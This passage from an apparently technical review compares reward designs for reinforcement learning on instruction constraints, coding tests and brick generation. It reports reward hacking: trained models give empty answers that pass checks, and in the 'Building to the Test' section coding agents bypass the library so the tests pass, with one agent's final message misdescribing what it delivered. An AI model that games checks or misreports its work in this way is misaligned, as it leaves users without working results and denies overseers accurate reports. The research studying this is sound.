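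p(x | q, r) = p(r | x, q) p(x | q) / p(r | q).

The denominator is the same for every response, so the most probable response to the full prompt is the one that maximizes

log p(r | x, q) + log p(x | q).

The first term depends on whether the response satisfies the constraints, and the second depends on how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. A reward based on checks is a proxy for the first term and omits the second.

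Yoon and colleagues looked for this pattern in OLMo 3, a family of openly released models. They compared three pairs of versions, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In every pair, the later version satisfied more constraints but had a lower answer rating, and its responses were less likely given the request alone. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the constraint checks, because the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks.

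### CALIF

To isolate the effect, Yoon and colleagues trained models with and without a correction called CALIF, which adds the missing term to the reward in a limited form. The total probability of a response tends to fall as it gets longer, which would favour one-word replies, so they use the average log-probability per token:

ℓ(x) = (1/T) Σ log π(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here T is the number of tokens and π is a frozen copy of the starting model. Before training, this model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Their values of ℓ, both calculated from the request alone, set a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. If V is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies, its reward is:

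| Value of ℓ for the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | V |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | V + 0.1 if V > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

The lower bound withholds the bonus from responses that fit the request less well than the starting model's own attempt. The upper bound guards against repetition, which also raises ℓ because repeated phrases are easy to predict. If the sampled ℓ₀ exceeds ℓ₁, the reward is V up to ℓ₁ and zero above it.

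The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without visible reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. On average across the five setups, training on checks alone raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9% and lowered the answer rating from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6%, with an answer rating of 4.59.

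Training on checks alone lowered the average rating by 1.26 points even where the starting model's response had already passed, so satisfying more constraints doesn't fully explain the fall in ratings. CALIF left the average rating in these cases almost unchanged. In one case, a user asked what a piece of Python code does, and no word could appear more than five times. The starting model's explanation passed and was rated 7. After training on checks alone, the model replied only "config", which also passed but was rated 1. The CALIF version explained the code, passed and was rated 7.

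On prompts where responses went from failing to passing, the average rating fell by 2.05 points with checks alone and 0.28 with CALIF. This comparison is less direct because these prompts differ between the two methods, and CALIF's may be easier.

Tests on Qwen3-1.7B without visible reasoning show what each part of the reward does:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer rating | Average ℓ | Tokens per response |
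|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Direct bonus for likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Without the lower bound, the model gave short, empty answers, much as it did after training on checks alone. The direct bonus, which rises with ℓ and has no bounds, produced long, repetitive text with the lowest rating in the table. This suggests that the judge was not simply rewarding length.

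A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. A penalty strong enough to keep the rating at 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.0%, so it preserved the answers mainly by preventing the model from learning.

CALIF also helped on three benchmarks that score responses against detailed rubrics, beating the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checks alone beat them in 14. But the IFBench averages don't give the joint success rate, so they don't show which method produced more usable responses.

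### Adding a model judge to the reward

A more direct remedy is to have a model read the response. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge constraints such as style and content. The code and the judge each give a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average. The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need the judge.

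For a version of Tülu 3 with only supervised training, VerIF raised the IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5, while code checks alone raised it to 74.7. On CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, VerIF raised the score from 63 to 72, but code checks alone lowered it to 59.

General answers did not suffer as they did in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment. VerIF raised the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0, although a second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. The gain is weak evidence that the judge prevented reward hacking, because the Tülu model started from a much lower score than the model Pyatkin and colleagues trained. The judge assesses the listed constraints, so parts of the request that no constraint mentions can still go unscored.

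*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap by asking a judge whether the response fulfils the instruction's purpose. A response gets a reward of 1 if it passes this intent check and all the others, and 0 otherwise. A response that passes the other checks but misses the purpose therefore gets 0, as long as the judge recognizes the failure.

The researchers also wrote trap instructions to measure hacking. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a model fails if it returns the word "title" in brackets instead of an actual title. In training with program checks alone, the model's failure rate on the traps reached 65.7%, and a KL penalty didn't solve the problem. The intent check reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6% in the main comparison. Guo and colleagues keep the traps out of the reward so that training cannot teach the model to avoid them specifically.

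Judges also slow training. In VerIF, QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds to score each batch, roughly 80% of the training time, although a smaller judge reduced the hardware needed. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with rewards from two judges on two models. Training with the stronger judge led to higher answer ratings than CALIF on both models, partly because that judge used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation. But CALIF satisfied more constraints on both models and needed no separate judge.

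Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Replay Failures as Successes* that when a reward averages several checks, two responses can earn the same score while meeting different constraints, so the model gets no clear signal about which ones it missed. Rewarding only responses that meet every constraint avoids this, but a weak model may then almost never earn a reward. Their method deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction and treats the response as a success on what remains. If none of the remaining constraints covers the content of the request, this could reinforce a response that misses that content.

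### Building to the Test

Checks can also influence a system that uses them while it works, without further training. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, moving it from React to Angular, both frameworks for web interfaces. The agents had the original's working code as their specification, and 222 checks tested the table's behaviour, such as sorting and resizing columns.

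The tests had to run on a demo page because a library does nothing visible until another program uses it. A good solution would put the table's behaviour in the library and have the demo call it, but an agent could pass just as easily by writing the behaviour directly into the demo.

The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions described the tests as a development aid rather than the goal. In the third, the agent had the same access but looser instructions. After each run, the researchers checked whether the demo used the library for four functions: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation.

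| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed in each run, of 222 | Functions bypassing the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
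| GPT-5.5 | Yes, looser instructions | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. They delivered no demos, so the researchers wrote one for each library to score it. With access to the tests, 11 of 12 runs passed at least 221 tests, but in seven of those 11 the demo bypassed the library for at least one function. In the twelfth run, which passed 161, the agent never ran the test suite.

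Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the library's resizing code and all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demo had its own copy of the code. When they made the same change to a library that Claude's demo did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed. In another GPT-5.5 run, the agent delivered a single 1,758-line file instead of a library, although its final message described a set of standalone components.

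Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking, because a correct library would pass every test and the agents did reproduce the tested behaviour. Fidelity includes both how the table behaves and whether the code is reusable, but the tests measured only the table's behaviour. A benchmark builder could cover both by running the tests on a separate demo that calls the delivered library, as Ma and colleagues did for the runs without tests. This would require a fixed interface or an adapter for each library.

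The experiment covers only one task and 18 runs, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Ma and colleagues also leave open whether earlier training on test results caused the behaviour.

### Bricks that kept their shape

In brick generation, reinforcement learning improved both validity and fidelity. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* describes STABLE, a model that receives a target shape as a list of filled cells on a 20 × 20 × 20 grid and writes a list of bricks. The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-2B to imitate stable structures, then used GRPO with a reward that has four parts:

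- **Collisions** cost 2 points for each cell that more than one brick occupies, up to a maximum of 10.
- **Shape** earns 5 times the overlap with the target.
- **Interlocking** earns up to 3 points, based on the share of bricks above the ground layer that rest on at least two bricks below.
- **Connectivity** earns up to 2 points, based on the share of filled cells connected to the main structure on the ground.

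The rewards for interlocking and connectivity apply only if the build has no collisions and stays inside the grid. The shape reward always applies, so the model learns about the target even from an invalid build.

The table compares the model after supervised training with the full system and with versions trained without some of the rewards.

| Version | Overlap | Builds without collisions | Cells connected | Interlocking | Bricks per build |
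|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.813 | 0% | 5% | 0.012 | 661.5 |
| All four rewards | 0.907 | 99% | 97% | 0.722 | 216.5 |
| No collision penalty | 0.897 | 72% | 91% | 0.734 | 247.1 |
| No connectivity reward | 0.919 | 93% | 73% | 0.709 | 230.0 |
| No connectivity or interlocking reward | 0.978 | 96% | 46% | 0.069 | 387.0 |

After supervised training, the model covered most of each target, but with colliding and disconnected bricks. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all the collisions and raised the overlap with the target from 0.813 to 0.907. The shape reward fell early in reinforcement learning, as the model moved away from the structures it had imitated, and then recovered.

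The structural rewards reduced fidelity. Without the rewards for connectivity and interlocking, overlap reached 0.978, but the model filled the targets with many small bricks that did not hold together. The shape reward is the most plausible reason that overlap stayed high in every version. Without it, a single well-built block would earn the maximum reward for every target. The evidence is indirect, though, because the ablations never removed the shape reward.

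The full system had a perfect stability score in a physical simulation, but that score covers only valid structures. Although 97% of filled cells were connected on average, only 49% of the builds were fully connected.

### How each reward ranks an empty pass

The table compares the rewards by the scores they give to three outputs: one faithful and valid, one faithful but invalid, and an empty pass. It assumes that each judge or likelihood measure correctly identifies the faithful outputs and the empty pass. In the brick row, these are a perfect build, a perfect shape with at least five collisions, and a well-built block whose overlap with the target is 0.2.

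| Reward | Faithful and valid | Faithful but invalid | Empty pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Checks and reward model | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CALIF | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| VerIF | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checks and intent judge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brick rewards | 10 | −5 | 6 |

The checks-only reward is the only one that scores an empty pass as high as a faithful, valid output, and it lowered fidelity in the experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues. CALIF and the brick rewards kept or improved fidelity, and adding a reward model kept most of it. All three still score an empty pass higher than a faithful output that fails the checks. Training could therefore preserve fidelity while still rewarding empty passes, as long as a faithful, valid output earned more and the model could learn to produce one.

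The fidelity term also has to be hard to raise without matching the target. In the direct likelihood experiment, the bonus was 0.1 × exp(ℓ). A passing response with the starting model's average ℓ of −1.50 would receive a reward of 1.022, while repetitive text that passed with an ℓ of −0.68 would receive 1.051. The reward included both terms in the Bayesian formula but was still higher for the worse answer.
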